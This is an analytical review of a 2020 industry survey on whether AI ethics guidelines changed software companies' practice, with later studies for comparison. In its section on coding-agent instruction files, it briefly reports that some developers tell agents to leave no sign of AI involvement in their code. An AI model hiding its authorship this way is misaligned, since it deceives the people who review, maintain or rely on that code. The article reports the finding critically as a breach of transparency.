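# The 2020 survey by Vakkuri and colleagues on AI ethics guidelines and industry practice

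## What the survey asked and what the companies answered

In *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020) surveyed 211 software companies and concluded that published guidelines on AI ethics did not appear to have notably affected practice. The answers were mixed. About half of the companies had a plan for software that behaves unexpectedly, for example, but 39% of respondents skipped a question about liability or did not know the answer.

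AI ethics guidelines are non-binding documents in which a government, a company or a professional body sets out the values that AI systems should respect. They multiplied in the late 2010s, as failures of AI and misuse of data made the news. Amazon scrapped a recruitment tool that had learned from past hiring data to prefer men, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook users' data for advertising without their consent. *AI Ethics in Industry* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) lists national reports from Germany, Finland and France that stressed ethics, and guidelines or recommendations from Intel, Google and Microsoft, all from 2017 and 2018. Two of the best-known documents, *Ethically Aligned Design* from the engineers' professional body IEEE and the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, date from 2019. *Ethics in AI* (de Lamare, 2022), a master's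 thesis that reuses the survey's data, counts almost a hundred such documents, citing a 2019 review.

There was little evidence on whether the guidelines had changed what software developers did. As far as Vakkuri and colleagues knew, nobody had yet surveyed companies about their practice in AI ethics. Earlier surveys had mostly reviewed documents, such as the guidelines themselves or descriptions of AI projects. Researchers who questioned people had studied public opinion or asked for evaluations of the guidelines, rather than asking companies what they did.

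### The four notions behind the questions

The questions covered transparency, predictability, accountability and responsibility. Accountability, responsibility and transparency are the "ART principles", which the computer scientist Virginia Dignum had proposed for AI. In their framework paper, Vakkuri and colleagues used *Ethically Aligned Design* as a guide to break each ART principle down into things that a developer does or feels. Accountability, for instance, became preparing for unexpected events, preparing for misuse, handling errors and keeping data secure. The survey article cites an earlier paper, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), for more detail on the research model.

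Transparency means being able to understand how a system works, who made it work that way, and why. Developers lose some transparency when they build another firm's component into their system without knowing how it works. Two of the three healthcare software companies in the group's earlier interview study, *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), worked largely this way.

Predictability, which the survey treats as part of transparency, means the system does what people expect. The article's example is a smart thermostat, which should keep a home at a comfortable temperature whatever it learns about its residents' habits.

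Accountability covers who is liable to whom, for what and why, including under laws and regulations. If diagnostic software misses a tumour, for example, the question is whether the hospital or the software company is liable, and to whom.

Responsibility means doing what one believes is right, whether or not one is liable. Vakkuri and colleagues admit that this notion is vaguer than the others, and they don't tie it to any particular idea of morality. For example, one team interviewed in *Implementing Ethics in AI* thought it was enough to leave responsibility with the user and to stress that its system did not make the formal diagnosis. That may well settle the team's liability, but not whether the team should worry about a user who trusts the system anyway.

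Transparency comes first in the framework because the other principles depend on it. Someone who does not understand how a system works cannot find out why it failed, and so cannot determine who is responsible.

The survey did not ask about fairness, meaning equal treatment by AI systems and a fair spread of their benefits. This is probably because the researchers built the framework in late 2017, when fairness was only emerging as a theme. By 2019 they counted it among the central themes. The omission matters because the survey article's first example of an AI failure, the Amazon recruitment tool, was a failure of fairness, and a company could have given a reassuring answer to every question and still have built such a tool.

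### Who answered, and how

The researchers collected answers from 249 people at 211 companies. Of these companies, 111 were Finnish, 53 were from the US, and 47 were from 18 other countries. About half of the companies (106) developed AI systems.

Respondents either took part in a structured interview, with the same questions for everyone, or filled in an online form. The researchers interviewed people face to face where schedules allowed, and collected most of the answers this way. They collected the American answers through SurveyMonkey Audience, a paid service that finds people to take online surveys. In the article, they don't report a response rate or explain how they picked the Finnish companies. Kultanen (2020), one of the four researchers, wrote in the master's thesis *Current state of practice on AI ethics implementation in the industry* that the survey's purpose was to generalise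 from the earlier interviews by using a larger sample. The larger sample is not a random draw from the world's software companies, so its percentages describe the companies in it better than they describe the industry.

Most respondents reported having some influence over the software their companies made. When asked how much they could personally affect what the software did, 68% chose a value from 4 to 7. The scale probably ran from 1 to 7, in which case that share includes people who chose the midpoint.

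The survey had three types of question. Demographic questions covered details such as the organisation's name and size. Likert questions used a graded scale, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or "not at all transparent" to "fully transparent". Open questions let respondents answer in their own words. The article deals mainly with the Likert questions. Some asked how important a principle was, and others asked about practical experience, such as whether the company had had trouble with unpredictable software.

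Vakkuri and colleagues give no dates for the fieldwork, but it must have taken place between late 2017, when they built the framework, and early April 2020, when the accepted article was already online. The EU's guidelines appeared in April 2019, so some companies may have answered before those guidelines existed. Vakkuri (2022), a doctoral dissertation on putting AI ethics into software development, includes the survey as the third of five articles and describes all five as qualitative research. That label fits the survey article, in which Vakkuri and colleagues report percentages and look for notable differences between groups without using statistical tests.

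### The answers, theme by theme

The IEEE Computer Society, which published the article in the July–August 2020 issue of its magazine *IEEE Software*, called the results "mixed", and the authors wrote of "mixed maturity". The figures are harder to interpret because they do not all have the same base. Some are shares of all respondents, and some are shares of those who answered the question. For others, the authors write only of "companies" or "organizations" and do not say whether they counted those that gave no answer. There were 38 more respondents than companies, so some companies must have answered more than once, and the authors do not explain how they combined those answers.

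**Liability.** When asked about liability, 39% of respondents either skipped the question or answered "I don't know". Vakkuri and colleagues took this as a sign that the theme was unfamiliar and that companies had overlooked it. That is plausible, but the figure combines people who said they didn't know with people who skipped the question for some other reason. A developer may also not know who is liable even though the company has settled the matter in a contract known to another department.

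**Responsibility.** Of those who answered, 36% thought that meeting the mandatory regulatory standards was enough, and that beyond this it was up to users to stay safe. The authors found this hard to reconcile with how much influence the respondents claimed over the software. When asked about harm caused by their software, 49% of those who answered said they felt responsible. Because 16% of respondents skipped that question, this is about 41% of all respondents. Many of them did not know who was ultimately responsible. These answers can be consistent, because people can feel bound to prevent harm without knowing who would be held accountable for it. But they suggest that any care these developers took came more from their own conscience than from company arrangements.

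Of those who answered the question about documentation, 43% considered the regulatory minimum sufficient. A further 26% reported little or no documentation, presumably out of the same group, though the authors do not state the base. If so, roughly seven in ten either documented no more than the law required or thought they needed to do no more.

In a separate result, the share of companies that said they could trace development decisions back to individuals was also 43%. This is a demanding standard, and Vakkuri and colleagues doubted that many of the companies met it, because the same companies' open answers suggested otherwise. The documentation figures add to the doubt. About seven in ten respondents had minimal or scarce documentation, so at least some of the companies that claimed traceability must have been among them. Some of these may have worked under rules that require traceable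 decisions anyway. Others may have been small enough for everyone to remember who had decided what, although that knowledge could be lost when somebody left.

The companies did regard transparency as important when asked directly. Vakkuri and colleagues suggest that this mismatch arose because respondents were thinking of the system and not of how it was built, whereas the definition above covers both.

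**Predictability.** The companies looked better prepared here. A fallback plan for irregularities existed at 48% of organisations, though many other respondents had no plan for unexpected behaviour or did not know whether they had one. By far the largest group of respondents considered their systems predictable. Yet 34% of companies had met problems because a system did something unexpected, which the authors call a possible contradiction. It may be a mild one. Software can behave as expected for years and go wrong once, and both answers would then be honest. (The framework files fallback plans under accountability, while the article discusses them together with predictability. The theme a figure belongs to is to some extent a matter of choice.)

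Of the organisations, 51% felt that their system could not be misused. This answer is harder to excuse, because very little software is beyond misuse, and a company that thinks its own is has no reason to take precautions. Preparing for misuse is one of the actions that the researchers had drawn from *Ethically Aligned Design*, so the figure relates fairly directly to the guidelines' recommendations. Vakkuri and colleagues do not state whether it includes organisations that skipped the question.

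Companies thought about transparency mostly toward their own development team, and to some extent toward the user. Few considered transparency toward public authorities, and 19% answered "I don't know" to the question about it. It is unclear from the article whether that is 19% of all respondents or only of those who gave some answer.

### What companies wrote in their own words

Vakkuri and colleagues report that the open answers made companies look worse than the Likert answers did. This claim is important because it affects how to read every figure above, but they quote none of the open answers. De Lamare's thesis fills a little of this gap. Its data set has 140 companies rather than 211, an unexplained difference. Sixty of the 140 said AI was somehow involved in their software development, and about 20 of those had answered only the multiple-choice questions. That left 40 companies and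 20 relevant open questions.

One of these questions was whether considering accountability, responsibility, transparency or predictability showed in practice in the company's development processes. Of the answers, 29 were "yes" and 7 were "no", and four of the seven "no" answers came from companies with fewer than ten people. These results appear much more favourable than those in the article, but a "yes" is easy to give. De Lamare also words the question in two ways, one about practice and the other about company policy, so it is not certain which the companies were affirming.

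Another question asked what benefits the company had gained from considering the four notions. Eight answers mentioned trust, customer loyalty or the company's image, five mentioned better software and three mentioned saving money. About a fifth of the answers were "don't know". The thesis also covers a multiple-choice question on which of the four notions were relevant for the organisation to discuss, now and in the future. Companies chose accountability least often for both periods. De Lamare wonders whether they were unwilling to accept accountability or found it too obvious to need discussion, but the data don't show which. The low interest is consistent with the 39% who had no answer on liability.

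### AI companies against the rest, and Finland against the US

The researchers originally meant to use the survey to find out how much better versed in AI ethics the AI companies were than other software companies. The two groups gave very similar answers, so the researchers pooled the results, and all the percentages above are for the whole sample. The answers were similar even on predictability, despite machine learning's reputation for surprising behaviour. Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that companies were treating AI as just another feature when it came to ethics. They based their view that AI ethics was still "in its infancy" mostly on this comparison, and less on any single percentage.

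The article gives no separate figures for the two groups, so it is unclear how similar their answers were. With 106 companies in one group and 105 in the other, and answers near 50%, the standard error of a difference is √(0.25 × (1/106 + 1/105)), or about 7 percentage points. By the usual rule of two standard errors, a gap between the groups would have to reach roughly 13 or 14 points to stand out from chance, even in a random sample. The comparison can therefore rule out that AI companies were far ahead of the others, but not that they were somewhat ahead.

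The article also leaves some doubt about which companies counted as AI companies. It describes them in one place as companies that developed AI systems and in another as companies "developing or deploying" one. To identify AI companies, de Lamare used a broader question, asking whether AI was "somehow involved" in the company's software development. Some companies that said yes described using AI for analysis or to speed up their operations. If the researchers sorted the 211 companies by the same question, their AI group included firms that only used AI tools as well as firms that built AI products, which would make the group look more like the other companies.

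The comparison between Finnish and American companies showed no notable differences either. Vakkuri and colleagues mention only one contrast: the Finnish companies worked in more regulated industries and seemed to put more weight on following industry regulations as a result. With 111 companies on one side and 53 on the other, a gap would have to be larger, about 17 percentage points, to stand out from chance. The American companies came from the paid online service, while most of the full sample answered face to face. People tend to present themselves more favourably to an interviewer than on a web form, so the difference in method could have hidden a real difference between the countries or made a small one look larger.

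## Does the survey show that guidelines had little effect?

Vakkuri and colleagues hedged their claim, writing that "it would appear" the guidelines "have not had a notable impact on practice". They added that others had already suspected this, citing *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) by the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt. That paper gives reasons to expect little from principles but does not measure what companies do, so the evidence for the claim has to come from the survey.

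They do not spell out how they got from the answers to the claim. Their reasoning seems to be this:

1. The guidelines recommend certain practices to developers of AI.
2. Many companies lack those practices.
3. AI companies answered much as other software companies did.
4. Therefore the guidelines have not notably changed practice.

The low figures alone don't show that the guidelines had little effect, because practice might have been even worse before they came out. Comparing AI companies with companies that had no AI makes the argument much stronger. If guidelines written for AI had worked, the AI companies should stand out. The other companies serve as a rough control group, since anything that changed the whole software industry should have changed them too. The researchers had also expected to find a difference, so bias is less likely to explain why they found none.

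They also had an explanation for why guidelines would fail. A company must first turn a guideline into something its developers can use, but in 2020 the available tools dealt with only small parts of the development process, and no method covered a whole project.

### Did the questions match the guidelines?

The EU's guidelines include a fallback plan among their requirements and recommend documenting the data and processes behind a system's decisions. Low scores on those two points are therefore relevant to whether companies followed the guidelines.

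The survey covered only some of the EU document's seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. It dealt with transparency, accountability and part of technical robustness, but left out fairness and privacy, two of the most common themes in guidelines generally. A company might have responded to the EU document by testing its training data for bias or collecting less personal data, and neither step would have improved its survey answers. Still, the omission did not necessarily make the guidelines look less effective than they were. In *How Do Software Companies Deal with Artificial Intelligence Ethics?*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2022) compared the practices of 39 companies with the seven requirements and found that fairness was among those the companies had not tackled.

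The comparison between AI companies and the rest is also limited because it relies on questions about general software practice. To explain why the groups looked alike, Vakkuri and colleagues cite a study according to which 90% of the work in an AI project is the same as in any software project. Documentation, fallback plans and records of who decided what all belong to that 90%. If the guidelines mainly changed the work specific to AI, such as choosing training data or explaining a model's output, these questions would have missed most of the change.

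### Nobody reported whether companies knew the guidelines

Vakkuri and colleagues report no answers on whether respondents had heard of, read or used a guideline. They say they cover the Likert questions in full, and they list the topics as the developer, liability, responsibility, unexpected operation and transparency. The open questions that de Lamare quotes do not mention guidelines either. By contrast, *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) surveyed 414 people in AI roles and covered their familiarity with ethics principles and government initiatives.

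Without that information, it is hard to tell why the guidelines failed, if they did. Kultanen, drawing on the survey and the earlier interviews, concluded that developers did not know the academic discussion of AI ethics and thought the subject important only in principle. Vakkuri wrote in the dissertation's abstract that developers struggled to turn abstract guidelines into concrete actions, which implies that at least some of them had tried. Kultanen's conclusion may be true of some companies and Vakkuri's of others. The claim that guidelines had little effect would be supported most directly if developers had never heard of them, because a document is unlikely to change the work of people who don't know it exists. Even then, guidelines could affect developers indirectly, for example through a company policy written by a manager who had read them.

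The lack of a question about awareness also makes a real effect easy to miss. Suppose, as an invented example, that one AI company in five had worked with a guideline, and that half of those companies adopted a fallback plan because of it. The share of AI companies with a plan would then rise by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Many people would call that a notable effect. But with groups as small as the survey's, a true lead of 10 points would stand out from chance in only about three surveys out of ten. If the researchers had known which companies used a guideline, they could have compared users with non-users and looked for a difference of 50 points instead of 10. (Users might also have been more conscientious to begin with, so that comparison would have had problems of its own.)

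A large effect, such as a true lead of 20 points for AI companies, would show up in about four out of five surveys of this size. The similar answers from the two groups are therefore some evidence against a large effect confined to AI companies, provided the groups were alike before the guidelines appeared.

### One measurement, with nothing before it

That proviso is a serious one, because nobody, as far as the authors knew, had measured the same practices earlier.

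In another invented example, if 30% of both AI companies and other companies had a fallback plan before the guidelines, and both shares had risen to 48% by the time of the survey, practice would have improved a great deal. The researchers would still have seen what they did see, which was that about half of the companies had a plan and there was no notable difference between the groups.

Guidelines for AI could have helped to cause such a rise in both groups. A fallback plan is useful for any software, and some of the "other" companies may already have been reading about AI, since the survey paper expected nearly every software company to be involved with it soon. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is at least as good an explanation. It had applied since May 2018, it carried fines, and Vakkuri and colleagues note that it was already forcing companies to act on how they handled data.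 A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, or show whether there was a rise at all.

The groups may also have started from different levels. A standard way to estimate an effect is to take the change in the group that a measure was meant for and subtract the change in the other group:

effect = (AI after − AI before) − (others after − others before)

The survey supplies only the two "after" figures. If these are equal, they cancel out, and the formula reduces to:

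effect = others before − AI before

So equal answers imply no effect only if the two groups started at the same level. If 30% of AI companies and 48% of the others had once had a fallback plan, and 48% of both groups had one now, the estimated effect would be 18 percentage points. AI companies could plausibly have started behind, because many were probably young firms, which tend to have fewer written procedures. They could equally have started ahead, in which case the same answers would mean that they had declined relative to the others.

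The third step of the argument, the similarity between the groups, is therefore compatible with the guidelines succeeding, failing or having no effect, though none of this is evidence that they worked.

Timing weakens the claim further. The final versions of the IEEE and EU documents were at most about a year old when the last answers came in. The IEEE had published drafts from 2016 onwards, but a year is not long for a company to change its habits, templates and perhaps contracts so that it documents its decisions. The fairest reading of the claim is that the guidelines had not had a notable impact yet. Practice also changed afterwards. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies spanning six years and found meaningful progress along with persistent problems.

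### Can one trust what companies said about themselves?

All the figures are self-reported, and nobody inspected the respondents' documents or code. Vakkuri and colleagues suspected from the open answers that respondents described their companies too favorably. If so, practice was worse than the percentages suggest.

This helps the authors' case in one respect. Companies that had absorbed the language of the guidelines should at least have known what to say, and AI companies had the most reason to learn it. Yet AI companies did not describe themselves notably better than the others did, which suggests that the guidelines had not become widely familiar among them.

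Respondents can also understate what their company does because they may not recognise an everyday routine under an unfamiliar name. For instance, most software teams use version control, which records who changed which line of code and when. This provides some of the traceability recommended in the guidelines, but a developer might not think of it when asked about tracing decisions.

The American answers, which cover a quarter of the companies, came from a paid panel, and the researchers describe no check on whether its members had the jobs they claimed. If some hurried through the form or misstated what their company did, their answers would be much the same for AI companies as for the rest, making any real difference between the two groups look smaller. The researchers could have repeated the comparison without the panel, but they do not report doing so.

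De Lamare's rereading of the open answers, which counted 29 "yes" and 7 "no", is more favourable. De Lamare concluded that ethics did play a role in AI development, though not a strongly guiding one. This can be reconciled with the survey article, despite the apparent contradiction. In the question behind the count, Vakkuri and colleagues also asked *how* the four notions showed in development. De Lamare counts the "yes" answers without reporting the explanations that followed them, and a company could write "yes" and then describe little of substance. Such answers could well have caused the doubts that Vakkuri and colleagues had.

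The count is also less reliable than it looks. It leaves out the 20 or so AI-using companies that skipped the open questions, perhaps because they had less to say about ethics. The share of "yes" would be 48% (29 of 60) if every company without a clear answer were counted as "no", and 88% (53 of 60) if they were all counted as "yes". De Lamare coded the answers alone, and Abrahamsson, one of the survey's authors, supervised the thesis, so it is not an independent check on the survey.

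De Lamare's data covers 140 companies, 71 fewer than the survey's 211. Leaving out the American companies would have left 158, and keeping only the Finnish ones would have left 111, so neither explains the gap. The gap also does not look random. The survey article counts 106 AI companies, while de Lamare found 60, using a question that was, if anything, broader. If the 140 companies were all among the original 211, then de Lamare's thesis omits at least 46 of the survey's 106 AI companies. That is at least 65% or so of the 71 missing companies, compared with 43% of the companies in de Lamare's data. The argument is about AI companies, and the published figures don't show whether the missing ones gave better or worse open answers.

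Even the favourable count would not show that guidelines had helped. The benefits that companies named, such as trust and better software, are commercial reasons, and a company could act on them without having read any guidelines. Guidelines are absent from the themes in the thesis, but de Lamare was not looking for mentions of them, so their absence proves little.

### How much of the claim survives

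The description of practice is much better supported than the explanation. Showing that practice was patchy requires no earlier measurement or control group, and the most likely bias, respondents flattering their own companies, would mean that it was even patchier. Much the same is true of liability. The 39% who gave no answer may not have known or may only have been reluctant to say. Either way, a topic on which so many people who influence software gave no answer was not a settled part of their work.

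It is reasonable to suspect that the guidelines were at fault. The similar answers from AI companies and the lack of methods for putting guidelines to use are consistent with that suspicion. They are also consistent with an effect that was modest, shared by both groups, or had not had time to appear. The wording "it would appear" is about as strong as the data allow, and citing the survey as proof that guidelines do not work goes beyond the article's conclusion.

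## What other studies found, before and since

The 2020 survey could not show whether developers who knew a guideline acted differently from those who did not. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) had tested a similar question in an experiment comparing people who had just seen a code of ethics with people who had not. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, adopted the code in 1972 and updated it in 2018. The code covers computing in general rather than AI.

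### An experiment with a code of ethics

The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US, and the professionals had at least five years' experience. All of them read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

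Everyone then answered 11 short dilemmas by picking one of two actions or "unsure". McNamara and colleagues took seven of the dilemmas from posts on a question-and-answer site for programmers and adapted four from an earlier study of business students. In one dilemma, the developer can either copy data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home or stay late at work.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, among students or professionals. On the hard-drive question, 84% of the professionals chose to stay at work whether or not they had seen the code. Another dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal and asked about writing software that evades a test. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 21 out of 49 would write it, compared with 21 out of 56 of the others. (The table of results labels the actions only A and B. But no student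 who recognised the scandal was willing to write the software, and the student numbers fit that only if A means writing it.)

Unlike in the survey, the researchers in this experiment randomly chose who saw the code and knew that those people had it in front of them. For the students, they also logged activity on the page with the full text. The result did not change when they left out two students who had neither opened the code nor spent half a minute on the company description.

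The experiment was small, though. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, and answers near 50%, a gap would have to reach about 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. For the students it would have to reach about 25, and correcting for the 11 dilemmas tested raises both figures. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the text of a code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Participants only said what they would do, with no deadline or manager to influence them.

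The result is therefore evidence that reading a code does not have a large effect on the choices developers say they would make. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri and colleagues cited the study for the claim that the code had had no impact on practitioners' work practices, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The result also does not show that codes of ethics are ineffective in general. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no effect.

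McNamara and colleagues did find that knowing the Volkswagen story seemed to matter. None of the 19 students who recognised it would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. They suggest that developers may learn more from a notorious case than from a code of ethics. That is possible, but the study did not assign students to know the story, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

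### Practices that companies did not call ethics

A guideline could also have an effect through a company's routines, which an experiment on individuals would miss. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. The companies ranged from a healthcare software firm with fewer than 25 employees to a consultancy with more than 100,000.

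All six interviewees agreed that considering ethics was useful for their organisation, but all six answered "no" when asked whether their AI development practices took it into account. On its own, this looks like strong support for the claim that guidelines change little.

But the same people also described a good deal of relevant work. The healthcare company had removed functions from its system to make it more predictable. Four of the five companies took steps to keep track of who had decided what during development, mostly through documentation. All six interviewees could describe some response to a mistake by their system, although two described little more than reacting and apologising. One interviewee, a chief technology officer, avoided the word "ethics" because everyone understood it differently and people could feel it had nothing to do with their work. The "no" answers may therefore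 reflect how interviewees understood the word more than what their companies did. The 2020 survey partly avoided this problem by asking about specific things such as fallback plans.

The reasons behind these practices are better evidence. For each practice, the researchers noted what had driven it, such as a customer's need, the company's need, legislation or professionalism. In many cases they found no clear driver, and they list no ethics guideline as a driver. The interviewees disagreed with the guidelines on one point. The IEEE document encourages developers to give users technical details of a system, but the interviewees saw little reason to, because they thought users would gain nothing from them.

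The interviews support the claim, but they covered only five companies, at a time when the best-known guidelines were new or still in draft. They are also not independent of the survey, since the same group ran both and built both around the same four notions.

In their 2022 comparison of 39 companies with the EU's seven requirements, Vakkuri and colleagues again found a notable gap. The companies had especially failed to tackle fairness and social and environmental well-being, which the researchers describe as new kinds of requirement for software development. This pattern is more informative than the gap itself, because a company can meet part of a requirement such as technical robustness through ordinary good engineering, without having read any guideline. Progress on the new requirements would have to come from guidelines, and the companies had done least on those. It is unclear whether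 the comparison used new data or answers from the 2020 survey, so it may not be separate evidence.

### Signs of change from about 2023

Most of the research on what companies do about AI ethics came out after the survey. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, of which 13 are from 2019 and 2020 and 107 are from 2023 to August 2025. The usual term in the later studies is "responsible AI", companies' current name for work on the fairness, transparency, safety and accountability of AI systems.

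Deng and colleagues describe a clear shift between earlier and later studies. In the earlier ones, many practitioners had never tested a system for unfair results, and some found biases by chance or raised them in "water cooler conversations". From 2023 on, many described established procedures for such tests. Documentation was a weak point in the 2020 survey, and studies up to 2022 often found that companies did not document this work at all. In a few recent studies, however, good documentation counted towards employees' performance targets. Companies also created specialised jobs, such as responsible AI engineer or AI ethics specialist.

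Some of the reviewed studies link a change to a particular guideline. In a 2023 study, practitioners credited Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, which gives practical guidance to designers and product teams, with revealing risks to customers that they had overlooked. A 2024 study found that the Australian government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles had shaped what Australian practitioners knew about AI ethics. These are the most direct counterexamples to the view that guidelines change nothing. The first also fits the 2020 article's explanation of why guidelines fail, because a practical guidebook leaves a company with less to work out for itself than a list of values does.

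Plenty of evidence points the other way. More than 100 of the 161 papers report that the available policies, guidelines and tools were too abstract for real projects. One of them, a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe, found that companies still struggled to apply big technology firms' guidelines, largely because these did not correspond to particular stages of development. More than 120 papers, or about three-quarters, mention that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners had too little time, money and staff for it, and start-ups had the most trouble. But these counts cover the whole period, so they don't show whether the problems have eased.

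### Why the trend is weaker than a repeated survey

To measure change properly, researchers would need to ask comparable samples of companies the same questions at different times. Deng and colleagues had to compare studies that differed in their questions, countries and job roles. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Interviews can show that a practice exists and how people do it, but they are a poor way to find out how common it is. Only 28 papers used surveys, and two reported controlled experiments.

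Differences in who took part in the studies could create an apparent trend where there was none. Suppose 10% of AI practitioners had a procedure for fairness testing in both 2020 and 2024. A researcher who interviewed ordinary developers in 2020 would have found almost none with such a procedure, while one who interviewed fairness specialists in 2024 would have found that nearly all had one. At least one of the recent studies that Deng and colleagues cite as evidence of established procedures did interview fairness specialists. This is unlikely to explain the whole trend, though, because the existence of enough specialists to interview is itself a change.

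One pair of studies comes closer to a repeated survey. In 2024, Oldfield and colleagues compared their respondents' views on fairness with those Holstein and colleagues reported in 2019, and found that a larger share of their own respondents considered fairness important. But Deng and colleagues point out that the two studies differed in their samples and designs.

For a study published in 2025, Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same 26 again in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the practitioners, whatever their own experience with AI ethics, felt that people had come to treat it as a more important issue. Differences between samples cannot explain this result. It is probably the review's best evidence of change in the years just after the 2020 survey.

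The interviews are evidence about perceptions, though. The practitioners could be right that people took AI ethics more seriously even if their companies tested and documented no more than before. Deng and colleagues also list Vaast's paper among those in which practitioners feared that the new processes would become box-ticking. The study had no comparison group, so the interviews cannot separate the effect of guidelines from the effects of new laws, scandals or growing public interest in AI.

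Most of the studies in the review concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). They call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose practices may be different. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and the review describes the growing use of fairness toolkits, including Fairlearn, which Microsoft produced. The review's long account of companies' failings suggests that this connection did not bias it much in the industry's favor.

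### Who knows the principles

*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* helps to fill one gap in the 2020 survey by examining who knew about the principles. Its 414 participants came from 43 countries and answered in August and September 2024. Just under half were in North America, and more than a quarter were in Europe.

Familiarity with the principles varied by job. Researchers and people in oversight roles, such as product managers, generally knew most of them better than others did. Software testers and specialists in security or privacy knew them less well, except for data protection and the right to privacy. Women, government workers and employees of mid-sized companies also reported more familiarity.

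Managers and requirements analysts (who work out what a system has to do) were also more active in building ethical guidelines into development processes and documents. This makes it more plausible that guidelines affect developers indirectly. If they do, a survey that asked only testers about guidelines would underestimate the guidelines' influence.

More surprisingly, participants from the EU, the UK and the wider European Economic Area were less familiar than North Americans with most principles and government initiatives, even though the EU had issued some of the best-known guidelines. The exceptions were data protection, the right to privacy and the EU's AI Act, which is a binding law. The review by Deng and colleagues, by contrast, found consistently higher awareness among European practitioners. The two findings may be compatible, because the European awareness in the review was mainly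 about privacy and security, and practitioners often traced it to the GDPR. Europeans may know the topics their laws cover better than other AI ethics topics.

These differences are more useful than the overall level of familiarity. Participants came from the paid research platform Prolific and from sites such as Reddit and LinkedIn, and those from Prolific had to use AI tools at least once a week. Participants also rated their own knowledge. The survey was run only once, so it cannot show whether more people know the principles now than in 2020.

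### What developers write down for coding agents

Nearly all this evidence depends on what people told researchers. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, instead studied instructions that developers had written for their own use in steering coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software with some independence. Developers keep these instructions in files alongside the code and may, for instance, tell an agent to ask before deleting anything.

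Gao and colleagues collected 40,079 such files from 8,893 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, most recently in August 2026. Two language models checked each section of each file against Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, and the researchers compared a sample of the results with human judgements. They found at least one ethics-related statement in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. The models sometimes flagged irrelevant files or missed relevant ones. Adjusting for both kinds of error, using the researchers' estimated rates, gives about 38% of files.

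Accountability was the most common principle, with statements in 20.6% of the files. Transparency came next at 16.0%, ahead of privacy and security at 15.1% and reliability and safety at 14.4%. Only 5.6% of the files had anything on fairness. The other three principles (human-centred values, the chance to contest a decision, and human, social and environmental well-being) each appeared in about 1% of files or fewer.

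Gao and colleagues counted any instruction whose content matched a principle, whatever the developer's motive, so the 39.4% does not measure the share of files that guidelines had influenced. They acknowledge that some of these instructions may simply be good engineering. For example, an instruction to keep passwords out of the code counts towards privacy and security, but a developer could think of it without an ethics guideline.

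The researchers also read 679 of the files closely. Of the 95 they read for accountability, 60% required a person to approve the agent's actions, but only 16% called for a person to review the results. Fifteen files dealt with crediting AI for its contributions. Six of those included instructions to leave no sign that AI had been involved, which directly contradicts transparency as most guidelines describe it.

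None of the 93 files they read for fairness mentioned discrimination or bias, although the Australian definition of fairness explicitly includes unfair discrimination. The files were about things like translating an interface or making it usable for people with disabilities. Since none of the 93 did, probably fewer than about 3% of all fairness-related files mention either, which is fewer than one in 500 of all the files. The companies in the 2022 comparison had also neglected fairness.

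The kind of software involved may be part of the explanation. A program that converts file formats is unlikely to discriminate against anyone, so its instructions would not mention discrimination even if its developers knew the guidelines. A company that builds a recruitment tool has much more reason to mention it, but may well keep its code private, and Gao and colleagues studied only public projects. They also did not test whether the agents followed the instructions in those projects.

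## What follows for governing AI by principles

If Vakkuri and colleagues were right that guidelines had done little to change industry practice by 2020, governments and companies could give developers a working method, turn some of the principles into law, or keep publishing principles because they might lead to laws and standards. They could do all three, but the people who favour each course disagree about why companies had done so little.

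### Turning principles into tasks

Vakkuri and colleagues thought developers lacked a method. They advised companies to treat ethics as a non-functional requirement, meaning a quality the software must have, such as speed or security, rather than a task it performs. The product owner, who decides what a team builds next, should add ethics to the team's task list as user stories, which are short statements of what somebody needs from the software. An invented example for a recruitment tool is "As a rejected applicant, I want to see the main reasons, so that I can point out a mistake". A team can build and test that, which is hard to do with an instruction to be transparent.

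Vakkuri and colleagues also warned against three mistakes. A company should not hand ethics to a high-level committee, because it cannot outsource ethics any more than it can outsource quality. It should not leave ethics to developers without giving them a method, because they would have only their own abilities to rely on. And it should not appoint one person to take care of ethics, because the whole team needs to be involved. Vakkuri and colleagues also argued that acting early costs less, just as pipes cost less to install while a house is being built. This is advice rather than a finding, since the article has no figures on whether companies that made these mistakes did worse.

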